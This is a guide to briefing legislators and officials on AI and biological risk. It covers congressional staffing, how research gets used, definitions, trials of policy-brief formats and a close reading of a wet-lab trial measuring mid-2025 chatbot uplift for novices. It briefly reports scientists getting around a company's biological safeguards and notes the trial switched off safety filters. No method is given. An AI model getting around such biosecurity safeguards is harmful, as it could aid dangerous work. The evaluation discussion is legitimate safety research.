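# Writing and briefing on AI and biological risk for non-technical policy audiences

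## The readers, their decisions and the technical ideas they need

People who write and brief on AI and biological risk explain to legislators and officials, few of them scientists, what AI systems can do in biology, whether that makes a deliberate attack easier, and what a government could do about it. Biologists already use AI to predict the shape of proteins, analyse genomes and design drugs. Some life scientists, AI companies and biosecurity specialists argue that other people could use the same abilities to cause harm, while sceptics think the abilities are oversold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a short brief for members of Congress, reports that the United States has no overarching federal law with penalties for biosecurity, apart from the rules on a list of agents and toxins, and that Congress has passed no law creating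 broad powers to regulate AI. Policy consists mostly of executive orders, funding conditions and company practice.

That may be changing. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and national security experts in an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen synthetic DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the letter's organisers. On 5 November the White House issued a national screening policy for federally funded life science. The people a researcher briefs in late 2026 therefore have decisions to make, and what belongs in a briefing depends on which decision its reader can make.

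### Who the readers are

A member of Congress can vote on a bill, sponsor one, question a witness or write to an agency. Writing to an agency needs no majority. In June 2026 the Office of Sen. Ossoff (2026) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a letter on AI that asked, among other things, whether agencies planned tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what extra legal authority OSTP needed from Congress. A researcher could suggest a question like these in one paragraph to the right office.

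But biology competes with everything else a member of Congress hears about AI. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, members asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images, military systems that might refuse an order on moral grounds, energy use, and whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, includes no questions about biological weapons. Members also have little time for these topics. In an older survey of senior congressional staff, reproduced in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, 6 percent gave the top satisfaction rating to the time and resources members have to understand policy, and 62 percent were dissatisfied.

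Most of what a member reads on a subject comes from the personal office. In the Senate, a legislative assistant covers a portfolio of issues, writes the background memos and talking points, prepares the senator for hearings and recommends how to vote and which bills to co-sponsor. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* gives three to five years of related policy experience as the usual minimum for the job, with no mention of scientific training. A more junior legislative aide does similar work on a smaller portfolio. The legislative director reviews everything both of them produce. The researcher's sentence therefore reaches the senator, if it reaches the senator at all, after two people have rewritten it. (Offices differ a good deal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* cautions, so it is worth asking who covers biosecurity before sending anything.)

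Congressional staff are busy. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reported that 81 percent of senior staff felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. The exact figure deserves little weight, because only 138 of some 2,700 invited staff completed the survey, and overwhelmed staff may have been more eager to respond, or less able to. But the general finding agrees with other accounts of Congress.

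Committee staff work more directly on the text of laws than personal office staff do. They draft bills and amendments, choose witnesses, write questions for the chair or the senior minority member, and prepare rebuttals. Junior committee staff draft oversight letters. Policy staff usually answer either to the chair or to the senior minority member, so one committee may have two audiences. A page of background is often useful to a personal office, but a committee aide working on a bill needs more specific help, such as whether a definition in clause 4 would cover the wrong laboratories.

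Agency officials write the rules that apply between acts of Congress. On biosecurity, the process has roughly been that the president signs an order, OSTP drafts a policy under it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works out the technical standards. Officials have more time than legislators do. The administration scrapped the previous screening framework in 2025 and published its replacement in November 2026. But legislators can change the limits officials work within. The new policy binds only recipients of federal life-science money, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close the gap with bill text that already exists.

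The Congressional Research Service (CRS) makes no policy decisions, but it is worth a researcher's time because so many congressional offices consult it. In the 2024 fiscal year it answered 75,000 custom requests and wrote 2,500 confidential memos, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a newsletter critical of how the service is run. A 2004 rule requires its analysts to be neutral, which its own staff attacked as a ban on reaching conclusions. The November biosecurity brief follows the rule by listing things that Congress "may consider" without recommending any of them. CRS analysts can therefore use a clear finding stated with its limits, but not a recommendation.

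The nearest British counterpart is the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which First Branch Forecast rates as the gold standard for openness to outside experts. The European Parliament has its own research service, which publishes its reports and holds online briefings. Britain and the European Union assign the drafting of laws differently from Washington. British ministers introduce most of the bills that become law, and civil servants prepare them. In the EU, the Commission proposes legislation, which Parliament and the member states then amend. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes work on synthesis screening in both Britain and the EU. In Brussels, researchers can probably fix a definition most easily before the proposal reaches Parliament.

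American state legislators vote on state laws and budgets, some without any staff. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work which found that more than half of them value research highly, but fewer than a quarter say they can get good research. Most state policymakers prefer skimming to reading a full report. Legislators without staff have no one to translate research for them, and may read the researcher's own words on a phone between votes.

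### Four ways officials use research

Scott and colleagues list four ways research is used, including the one researchers tend to imagine, in which an official reads a study and then makes a decision.

Research has a direct use, which the academic literature calls instrumental use, when it informs the content of a policy. The November 2026 screening policy is a fair example. It takes account of the convergence of AI and biology and assigns NIST to write tests for screening systems. NIST has warned that AI could design sequences that current screening tools would miss. Nobody can trace the policy to a single study, and few policies have such a simple origin. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two decades of reactive steps that began after scientists built a virus by chemical synthesis in 2002.

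Conceptual use is a change in how an official understands the problem, whether or not a decision follows. One idea that has spread this way is that a dangerous design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, so the companies that make DNA are a good place to put a check. Senator Ossoff's letter looks like an example, because it is about AI but includes questions about DNA suppliers and their customers.

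A law can also borrow the methods of research, which Scott and colleagues call "process use". According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, Senator Tom Cotton's biosecurity bill, S. 3741, would set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require an assessment of existing federal powers. The most useful expert for a bill like this is someone who can explain what a good test would measure.

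Tactical use means citing research to defend a position the office already holds. For example, mandatory screening had sponsors in Congress well before the 2026 letter. A two-page handout for congressional offices from the advocacy group ARI (2026) lists an earlier bill and a letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats. If one of those ten members now quotes a new AI study in a speech supporting screening, that is tactical use. Researchers sometimes find this distasteful, but it is ordinary politics, and a member who is going to cite the study anyway should have the correct number.

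The four categories are not firm. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) replaces process use with "imposed" use, which an organisation's rules require. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for tracing research into policy, points out that tactical use is also hard to prove, because it depends on motive and policymakers may not admit to it or even notice it. This may explain why two Australian studies that Purtle and colleagues describe had different results. Tactical use ranked last, at 19 percent, when officials in Victoria reported their own habits, but first when researchers in Sydney interviewed officials about particular policy documents and scored the answers.

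Congressional staff seem to use science mostly to support established positions. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year on fellowships there. They called the use of science "strategic" when it supported an established position and "substantive" when it helped form a new one. Staff use was 73 percent strategic and 19 percent substantive according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary that a language model drafted and an editor checked. Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists' and Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress* (2024), which reports Akerlof's own account, gives 70 and 30 percent. The fellows showed almost the same ratio as the staff, despite their scientific training. This suggests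 that the institution sets the pattern and that scientific literacy does little to change it.

It is uncertain whether AI and biology follows that pattern. The interviews date from 2017 to 2019 and cover some of the most partisan subjects in Congress, whereas synthesis screening has sponsors in both parties. More offices may therefore still be undecided on screening, and presentation matters more in those offices. Staff told Akerlof's team that lack of time, missing contacts and badly presented information hindered them more when they were forming a position than when they were defending one. Purtle and colleagues found something similar among 224 state mental health officials. Those who complained that research summaries lacked a usable message, or that they had too little contact with researchers, made less direct and conceptual use of research, though the study found no such link for tactical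 use. Both studies are surveys, so neither can show that better writing would cause more use, but both suggest that any effect would come mainly while people are forming a position.

### Definitions a legislative assistant can repeat

According to Faunalytics, close to 60 percent of the staff in the Akerlof study had trouble conveying science to people outside the office. A definition for this audience has to stay accurate when repeated by someone who could not defend it under questioning. Each sentence in italics below is meant to be repeated in this way.

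- *A chatbot is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions in ordinary language, including questions about biology.* It can explain, summarise and troubleshoot. It does not hand anyone a physical substance.
- *A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes or analyses DNA sequences, proteins or other molecules, and someone still has to make and test what it proposes.* The second half matters, because many designs will not work. Staff who have read the CRS brief may think of AI and design tools as separate things, since it speaks of using AI "in conjunction with" them. It is worth asking which of the two a proposed rule is supposed to cover.
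- *A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models.* The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. That is a benchmark result. The headline is a claim about what amateurs can do with the system's help, and a score on questions cannot establish it.
- *A wet lab is a laboratory where physical biological work happens, as opposed to work on a computer.* The official phrase for the computer side is "in silico". A wet lab need not have a person at the bench, since some automated laboratories run experiments with almost no human involvement.
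- *Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use, usually the internet alone.* The comparison is the part that gets lost. The CRS brief describes uplift as an AI model's ability to increase a person's knowledge or skills, and by that wording a chatbot that recites a textbook provides uplift even to someone who owns the textbook.
- *Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve a good purpose or a harmful one.* It describes the tool and says nothing about the user. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around biological safeguards on its models; they were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm.
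- *Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before delivery.* ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares it to a security check: the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous ones, looks at who is asking, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers, which surprises people who arrive expecting a rule about AI.

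If there is time to explain only two terms, the most important are benchmark and uplift. A benchmark measures how well a model performs on a test, while uplift is how much the model improves what people can do. An official who confuses them will believe that a test score shows whether a model improves people's laboratory skills.

### Why the subject is hard to explain

Even when terms are well defined, the evidence is limited. Researchers can score a new model on a benchmark quickly, but measuring uplift requires volunteers, a comparison group and, if the question is about laboratory skill, a long time in a wet lab. As a result, there are many benchmark scores but few trials, and by the time a trial's results are published, newer models have usually overtaken the one its participants used.

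The policy facts also go out of date. Senator Ossoff's letter of June 2026 had to cite the 2024 screening framework from a web archive. The ChinaTalk article, written after the June open letter, said that Washington had "half-promised" a replacement. A memo that repeated that line in October would have been wrong by the second week of November. Dating every factual claim takes only a few words and shows the reader which ones to check.

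Readers also need to understand that most orders for synthetic DNA and most questions to chatbots are harmless, and that the outcome people worry about may never happen but could kill a great many. ChinaTalk gives the example of a screening system that works 99.9 percent of the time and still fails catastrophically because one capable person found the gap. The number is only an illustration, but the example shows why a good track record is less reassuring here than in, say, food inspection. It also shows how easily a writer can frighten readers with a possibility without saying how likely it is.

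Finally, writers should leave out some technical detail, because specifying the agent, the step or the gap in screening may help an attacker. Officials often judge experts by how specific they are, so writers have to establish credibility with other details, such as who ran the study, what they compared and how sure they are.

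## What trials with legislators show about format, messenger and contact

Randomised trials can show whether a change in presentation causes a change in behaviour, which the surveys of congressional staff and state mental health officials cannot. Researchers have run at least five with policymakers or people who work near them, varying the brief, the email or the amount of contact. These five covered child nutrition, child maltreatment, obesity, family policy and COVID-19, but not AI or biosecurity. Most of the trials measured a step long before a vote, such as whether someone opened an email.

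### What a written brief changes

Only the oldest of the five trials tracked whether reading a brief changed people's views of its subject. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, invited more than 75,000 people on development research mailing lists, and 807 signed up. One group received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition. A second received the same brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a well-known expert, and a third received that opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The control group received a brief on another subject. Everyone rated the evidence for several programmes before and after reading.

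The brief mainly helped people without an opinion to form one. The share of readers willing to rate the strength of the evidence rose by 11 to 27 percentage points compared with the control group, depending on the programme. The new opinions were fairly accurate. Readers who had started with no view rated the weak evidence for biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients) 1.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong). Readers who already had a view moved only from 2.7 to 2.4. Those who had thought most highly of the evidence beforehand found the brief more convincing than other readers did but mostly kept their opinions, so a member of staff who praises a brief may not have changed their mind.

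When Beynon and colleagues asked readers to state the brief's main point in their own words, some answered that biofortification was a proven solution, which was the opposite of what the brief concluded. Readers were much more willing to tell someone about the brief than to change a policy, so some who misunderstood it may have spread the mistake. Briefs on AI and biology could be misread in the same way, because the accurate summary is often that the evidence is limited.

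About 1 percent of those invited took part, and most of them worked for aid organisations or charities, so the participants were an unusual group. Only 233 were still answering after three months. For these reasons, a commentator for the World Bank classed the findings as interesting rather than convincing. The dropout rate was similar in all four groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but nobody knows whether legislators would respond in the same way.

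A later trial, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024), tested four styles of policy brief on elected local officials in the United States. The researchers invited 7,950 officials to read about zoning rules and obesity, and 331 finished the survey. Each official saw one version: a conventional summary in plain language, a pair of stories about people living under different zoning rules, the risks shown in simple numbers and pictures, or a mixture of the stories and the numbers. Of those who finished, 42 percent said they were likely to use the brief, with no detectable difference between versions. The trial had only about 80 readers per version, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

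The versions differed on one rating. Of those who read the conventional summary, 58.5 percent agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7 percent of those who read the stories. The gap is probably not due to chance, even allowing for the seven ratings the researchers compared. An earlier experiment on childcare policy found that stories raised support among Democratic legislators and lowered it among Republicans. Both results are reasons to hesitate before opening a brief on biological risk with a story about an invented attack, particularly if the brief is going to offices of both parties.

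### Getting an email opened

Unlike the participants in those two trials, legislators who receive an unsolicited email have not agreed to read it. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, measured how many of them open such emails. In spring 2021 they delivered 12,662 emails to 6,509 state legislators, in two rounds two weeks apart. The emails were about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health, and each linked to a one-page brief. One group received figures for their own state and an estimate of what maltreatment cost its public services, a second received the state figures without the costs, and a third received national figures without costs. The subject lines reflected these differences. An invisible image recorded each opening, but not whether a legislator or an aide had opened the email.

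In the first round, 22.8 percent of legislators opened the email with cost data, compared with 14.8 percent for state figures alone and 18.5 percent for national figures. (The paper reports the cost version's rate as "42.6% higher" than the rate for state figures alone, apparently dividing the difference by the average of the two. The usual calculation gives 54 percent, so it is safer to quote the rates.) The gain over national figures appeared only among Democrats: 28.4 percent opened the version with costs and 19.3 percent opened the version with national figures. Among Republicans, those rates were 17.4 and 17.8 percent, and only 11.3 percent opened the version with state figures alone.

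The number of emails makes these differences look more certain than they are. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators in the same state would not receive different ones. The trial therefore had only fifty independent units, and legislators in the same state tended to behave alike. A multilevel model, which accounts for this, gives almost the same estimate but far more uncertainty. The odds of opening the email were 21 percent higher with cost data than with national figures, but the interval (the range of effects plausible given the data) ran from 45 percent lower to 166 percent higher. The similarity within states could be partly technical, because some mail servers block the tracking image and legislators in one state may share a server.

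The party split is no more reliable, because it comes from the analysis that ignores this clustering. It doesn't justify writing one email for Democrats and another for Republicans. In the stricter analysis, Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to open the emails, whichever version they received.

Few legislators did more than open the email. In the first round, 18.7 percent opened it, 3.2 percent clicked through to the brief and 16 people, or two to three per 1,000 contacted, asked to speak to the researcher. No version did better than the others on clicks or requests to talk. The main finding and the researcher's request therefore belong in the email itself, because most people who open it will never see the brief.

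### Who the message comes from

Only the nutrition trial varied the messenger. Putting Haddad's name on the opinion piece did not change what readers believed. It made them more likely to say they would pass the message on, and there was weaker evidence that it made them more likely to report later that they had. Those reports may be somewhat unreliable, since 3 to 6 percent of each group had claimed to know the work of an expert the researchers had invented. In interviews, people who already knew Haddad's work were more likely to feel that his name had affected their reading. A famous scientist's name may therefore get a brief forwarded, but there is no sign that it makes the argument more persuasive.

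Purtle and colleagues sent every email from a university account, and they caution that emails from another sender might have produced different results. Survey evidence on trust is mixed. Scott and colleagues cite research in which policymakers trusted university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks, while Purtle and colleagues cite studies that found mistrust of researchers among legislators. None of the five trials used an AI company or an advocacy group as the sender, although both write to officials about AI and biology. A university researcher can reasonably state their affiliation early, but nobody has measured how much doing so helps.

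### Repeated contact

Two trials tested more ambitious outreach than a single brief. In the first, Scott and colleagues randomised about 4,050 state legislators who sat on health committees during the pandemic. They sent up to 75 emails over a year to 3,034 of the legislators and their staff, and none to the other 1,016. Each email came in a researcher's name, linked to a fact sheet of one or two pages and offered to answer questions. The team chose topics partly based on what legislative staff were already asking about. On average, each mailing led to two real exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify.

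The researchers then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows". Legislators who received the emails published 24 percent more posts containing such a phrase. The absolute increase was small, at an estimated 789 extra posts, or roughly one for every four legislators who received the emails. About 70 percent of legislators published no such post in 16 months. The researchers did not check the posts for accuracy, so a false claim introduced by "data shows" counted the same as a true one.

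Legislators who received the emails posted less about creating or sharing new knowledge. The abstract reports a 31 percent drop, but the detailed results give a rate ratio of 0.31, which means 69 percent fewer posts. Scott and colleagues suggest that these legislators may have felt that enough research already existed. That is only a guess, but it would matter to anyone who briefs Congress hoping to win money for new studies.

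In the other trial, reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomised 96 congressional offices in 2019 to test a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. The trial covered policy on children and families. A policy associate met staff in each participating office to ask what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The programme then matched the office with a small team of researchers, who met the staff and could prepare briefs, testify or comment on draft bills. Control offices received publicly available research summaries.

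After about six months, staff in the participating offices valued research as a way to understand issues (conceptual use) 7 percent more than staff in the control offices did. They did not value direct or tactical use more. Both groups were about equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, but about 23 percent more of the participating offices introduced one that contained research language.

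A change in the text of bills is a more impressive outcome than an opened email, but it has limits. The coders counted calls for new studies as well as references to existing ones, so a bill could qualify by ordering a report. Some offices may also have asked the researchers for wording, so the researchers could have written some of the phrases themselves. That would show influence, but not that the policy had improved. Crowley and Scott report in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. This is only a correlation, and sponsors with capable staff may be better at both citing evidence and passing bills.

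The Congress trial also randomised 226 researchers. Half received the programme's training and support, and the rest received standard written material on working with policymakers. Over the following months, researchers given only the written material reported a decline in their contact with policymakers, while those in the programme maintained theirs. This may be the most practical result for a research organisation, because it suggests that scientists need continuing help to stay involved, such as someone to arrange meetings and explain lobbying rules.

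It is unclear which part of either programme worked, because both combined well-chosen topics, short documents and personal contact, and neither trial tested these separately. The same research group at Pennsylvania State University designed and evaluated both programmes, so an independent trial would be valuable. A researcher working alone can still copy the first step and ask an office what it needs before writing anything. This takes little effort, though neither trial shows that it would work by itself.

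### What legislators say they want

There are many more surveys of policymakers' preferences than experiments on their behaviour, and most writing advice relies on the surveys. Smith, Mazzucca and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials*, analysed answers that 862 state legislators gave in 2012. Most gave a high priority to research that was understandable (61 percent), unbiased (61 percent), available when they had to decide (58 percent) and brief (55 percent). Smith and colleagues sorted the legislators into four groups:

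- Pragmatic consumers (36 percent) wanted short, clear research with information on cost-effectiveness.
- Uninterested skeptics (30 percent) gave few features of research a high priority.
- Highly informed supporters (25 percent) wanted almost everything on the list.
- Constituent-oriented decision makers (9 percent) wanted research that concerned their own voters and came from someone they knew or trusted.

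The groups are a reminder that one document will not suit everybody, but their sizes depend on how the analysts treated the answers. When they also counted the second-highest rating as a high priority, the best fit was three groups instead of four.

Legislators' behaviour in trials often differs from their stated preferences. In the surveys that Purtle and colleagues reviewed, Republican legislators valued economic evidence on mental health more than Democrats did, yet in the email trial cost data had no effect on Republicans. Legislators also say they want local data, but emails with state figures and no costs were no more popular than those with national figures, and Republicans opened them less.

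In the 2024 trial, 92 percent of local officials called data about their own area important, and those who did had seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. The interval around that estimate is very wide, from about 2 to 53 times the odds. The researchers did not vary the amount of local data, so the result only links one stated attitude to another and does not show whether adding local data makes officials more likely to use a brief.

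Only 20 percent of the legislators in the 2012 survey gave a high priority to research that supported a position they held, but the congressional staff whom Akerlof's team interviewed mostly used science to support positions they held. The comparison is loose because the two groups worked in different institutions. The survey figure may also be too low, since few officials are likely to tell a pollster that they want research to agree with them.

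Surveys give conflicting results on whether policymakers value briefs. Beynon and colleagues describe one in which 79 percent of respondents thought briefs were valuable, though critics called some of its questions leading. In another, respondents across Africa, Asia and Latin America rated briefs among the least useful sources, behind in-person events and advice from individual experts.

Researchers still have reason to write plainly and send briefs before decisions, as legislators ask. Doing so takes little effort, and the five trials are not evidence against it, because none compared plain language with jargon, or a brief that arrived before a decision with one that arrived after it.

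### How far the results apply to AI and biology

A brief on AI and biology may have more effect than one on a familiar subject. In the nutrition trial, far fewer people began with an opinion on whether biofortification worked than on whether home gardens did. The brief raised the share with an opinion by 22 percentage points for biofortification and by 4 points for home gardens, though the smaller increase could have been chance. Many legislators have probably never considered whether DNA suppliers should screen their customers, so the first clear explanation they get may matter a good deal, and a careless one could be hard to correct.

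The finding on cost data is harder to apply to AI and biological risk. Purtle and colleagues could multiply the number of reported child maltreatment cases in each state by an estimated cost per case. Nobody has a comparable count of biological attacks that used AI, so a state-by-state cost estimate would be mostly guesswork. A writer can still make the subject local by naming a state's universities and companies that make or order synthetic DNA, although no trial has tested whether this helps.

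Only one of the five trials took place in Congress, and none studied the agency officials who write screening rules. Few of the outcomes are close to an actual decision. The closest is from an earlier experiment that Scott and colleagues cite, in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to support it. That is encouraging for anyone explaining a screening bill, but a result from one experiment may not hold for a subject as unfamiliar as screening.

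Organisations that regularly write to hundreds of offices could collect better evidence themselves. Scott and colleagues randomised versions of their messages during the programme to find out which reached more people. A biosecurity group could do the same with two subject lines, counting replies and meeting requests as well as opens.

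## Turning a study result into a sentence an official can use

Few legislators who open an email go on to read the brief it links to, so a study often has to reach them in one or two sentences. It helps to first answer six questions about the study: who took part, which AI models they used and when, what the comparison group had, what everyone had to do, how large and how uncertain the effect was, and what the researchers did not test. The answers will not all fit, but a writer who has them knows what information each cut leaves out.

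The largest public trial of AI assistance in a wet lab is a good study to practise on, because it is easy to misreport as either reassuring or frightening. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which the team ran for Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology.

### Who took part, and what they did

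The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of these, 81 percent were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and another third studied some other science, technology or mathematics subject. Calling them "novices" may therefore wrongly suggest that they were random members of the public. The trial provides little evidence about people with no scientific education, and no direct evidence about trained biologists.

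The trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. A sentence about this trial should include a date beside "AI", or someone reading it in November 2026 will assume it means the chatbot on their phone.

The other 76 participants could use the internet but not AI. The AI group had the internet too, so the trial measured what AI adds to search engines, videos and online textbooks. Neither group could ask another person for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

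Both groups worked in a fully equipped lab. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use from a long stock list. Three core tasks represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and two other tasks were a warm-up in handling liquids and a measurement exercise. All the materials were low-risk. People could work on several tasks at once, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Staff judged this without knowing which group a sample came from.

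| Task | With AI and internet | With internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

### What "not statistically significant" means

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, which taken alone would mean AI made people about a fifth less likely to finish. But one more finisher in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher. Active Site also says in its plain-language summary that with so few finishers, one or two lucky people could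 change the result.

A result is statistically significant if it would rarely occur by chance when the treatment has no effect. The trial used the usual cut-off of 5 percent. Its P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people finish. AI may still have made a difference, and 0.759 is not the probability that it made none.

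Officials may also take "not significant" to mean "not important", so it is better to leave the phrase out of anything written for them. "The difference was small enough to be luck" is harder to misread.

The interval around the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. If 6.6 percent of people finish with the internet alone, between about 2 and 17 percent might finish with AI.

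A short calculation shows why a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose AI truly doubled the completion rate:

- The rate would rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a gap of 6.6 percentage points.
- With 76 and 77 people in the groups, luck would typically move the measured gap up or down by about 4.8 points (its standard error).
- To pass the 5 percent cut-off in a test that looks only for a benefit, the measured gap must be at least 1.645 times that figure, or about 7.9 points.

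The true gap is smaller than the gap the test requires, so the trial would detect the doubling only if chance widened the gap in the AI group's favour. That would happen about 39 percent of the time, so the trial would miss a true doubling about six times in ten. The stricter test that Hong and colleagues used would miss it more often. With five finishers in the internet group, that test required 13 in the AI group, but a true doubling would produce about ten. They calculated a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here is slightly less than a doubling.

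The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8 percent would finish using the internet and 40.4 percent using AI. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Expert forecasters also expected AI to help a good deal. But the tasks proved much harder than pilot tests had suggested.

A rough calculation from the trial's published counts puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 percentage points, far below the 21.6 points the planners assumed. This suggests that mid-2025 AI did not enable most beginners to finish these tasks in eight weeks. The trial does not show whether AI doubled the small share who could.

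### Smaller signs that AI helped

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded at that task with AI and 63 percent without it, which was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This is fair evidence that AI helped with growing cells, but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a writer who quotes only this result is choosing the best of several.

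The abstract also estimates, from a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Since that includes 1, the true effect could be nothing. The analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers added it afterwards, in this case because so few people had finished. Post-hoc results deserve less weight because researchers can try several analyses and report the most interesting. Here the alternative models gave similar pooled estimates, which is some reassurance.

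The upper limit of 2.62 is also the upper limit for the primary endpoint, so it is easy to attach an interval to the wrong number. Active Site's summary adds to the confusion by quoting a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which is the interval around the model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks together.

The AI group also made more progress on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that 21 of them were completed by more people in the AI group than in the comparison group. (Active Site gives 16 of 17 in its summary.) This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people must pass each step to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry through. In a separate model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. For an official worried about attacks, finishing matters more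 than partial progress, since someone who fails at the last step has produced nothing. Still, people who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time.

### What the trial did not test

In a commentary published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial team cautions that the trial directly addressed only the threat of a novice using AI to do lab work that they could not otherwise do. The trial did not include experienced scientists, who may be better at spotting a wrong answer and asking a good follow-up question. It also did not test whether anyone could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or work with a dangerous virus.

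METR also warns that nobody knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI. There are reasons for both. Participants had no safety filters to get around, which could make AI look more helpful than the public versions. On the other hand, many may not have used it well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and a determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks. (People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not be the answer.)

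"AI gave beginners little help in this trial" and "AI adds little biological risk" are separate claims. The trial is evidence for the first, within its limits. The second also depends on how much AI helps experts, what newer models can do, and everything an attacker has to do outside the lab.

Staff may also ask who paid for the study. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI companies), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. A hostile reader might also notice that the team changed its statistical test and lowered one success threshold after the trial began. The team made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour either group.

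### How others have reported it

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "did not substantially increase" completion but was "associated with a modest performance benefit". Both statements are defensible, but a hurried reader can quote whichever suits them. METR gives the same two findings and improves on the abstract by making clear that they are a snapshot of mid-2025, but it still uses the phrase "significant effect", which a legislative assistant may not know how to explain.

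The Economist's account, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, reports "no significant uplift" and adds that four people finished the core tasks with AI and five without it. Counts suit general readers because they show how few people the comparison rests on. The article later reports a warning from Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices at all could "synthesise a virus". Some participants did produce a virus, but it was harmless, and the researchers supplied the lab and the ingredients. Many readers who see the warning under a headline about bioterrorism will imagine a dangerous virus made without that help. They may also credit AI for it, although five of the nine finishers had no AI.

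According to the same article, Joe Torres, another senior author, thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. That may be right, but four fifths of the participants were studying science, technology or mathematics. The trial tested people with some scientific education and little lab experience, and anyone applying its results to other groups should say that they are extrapolating.

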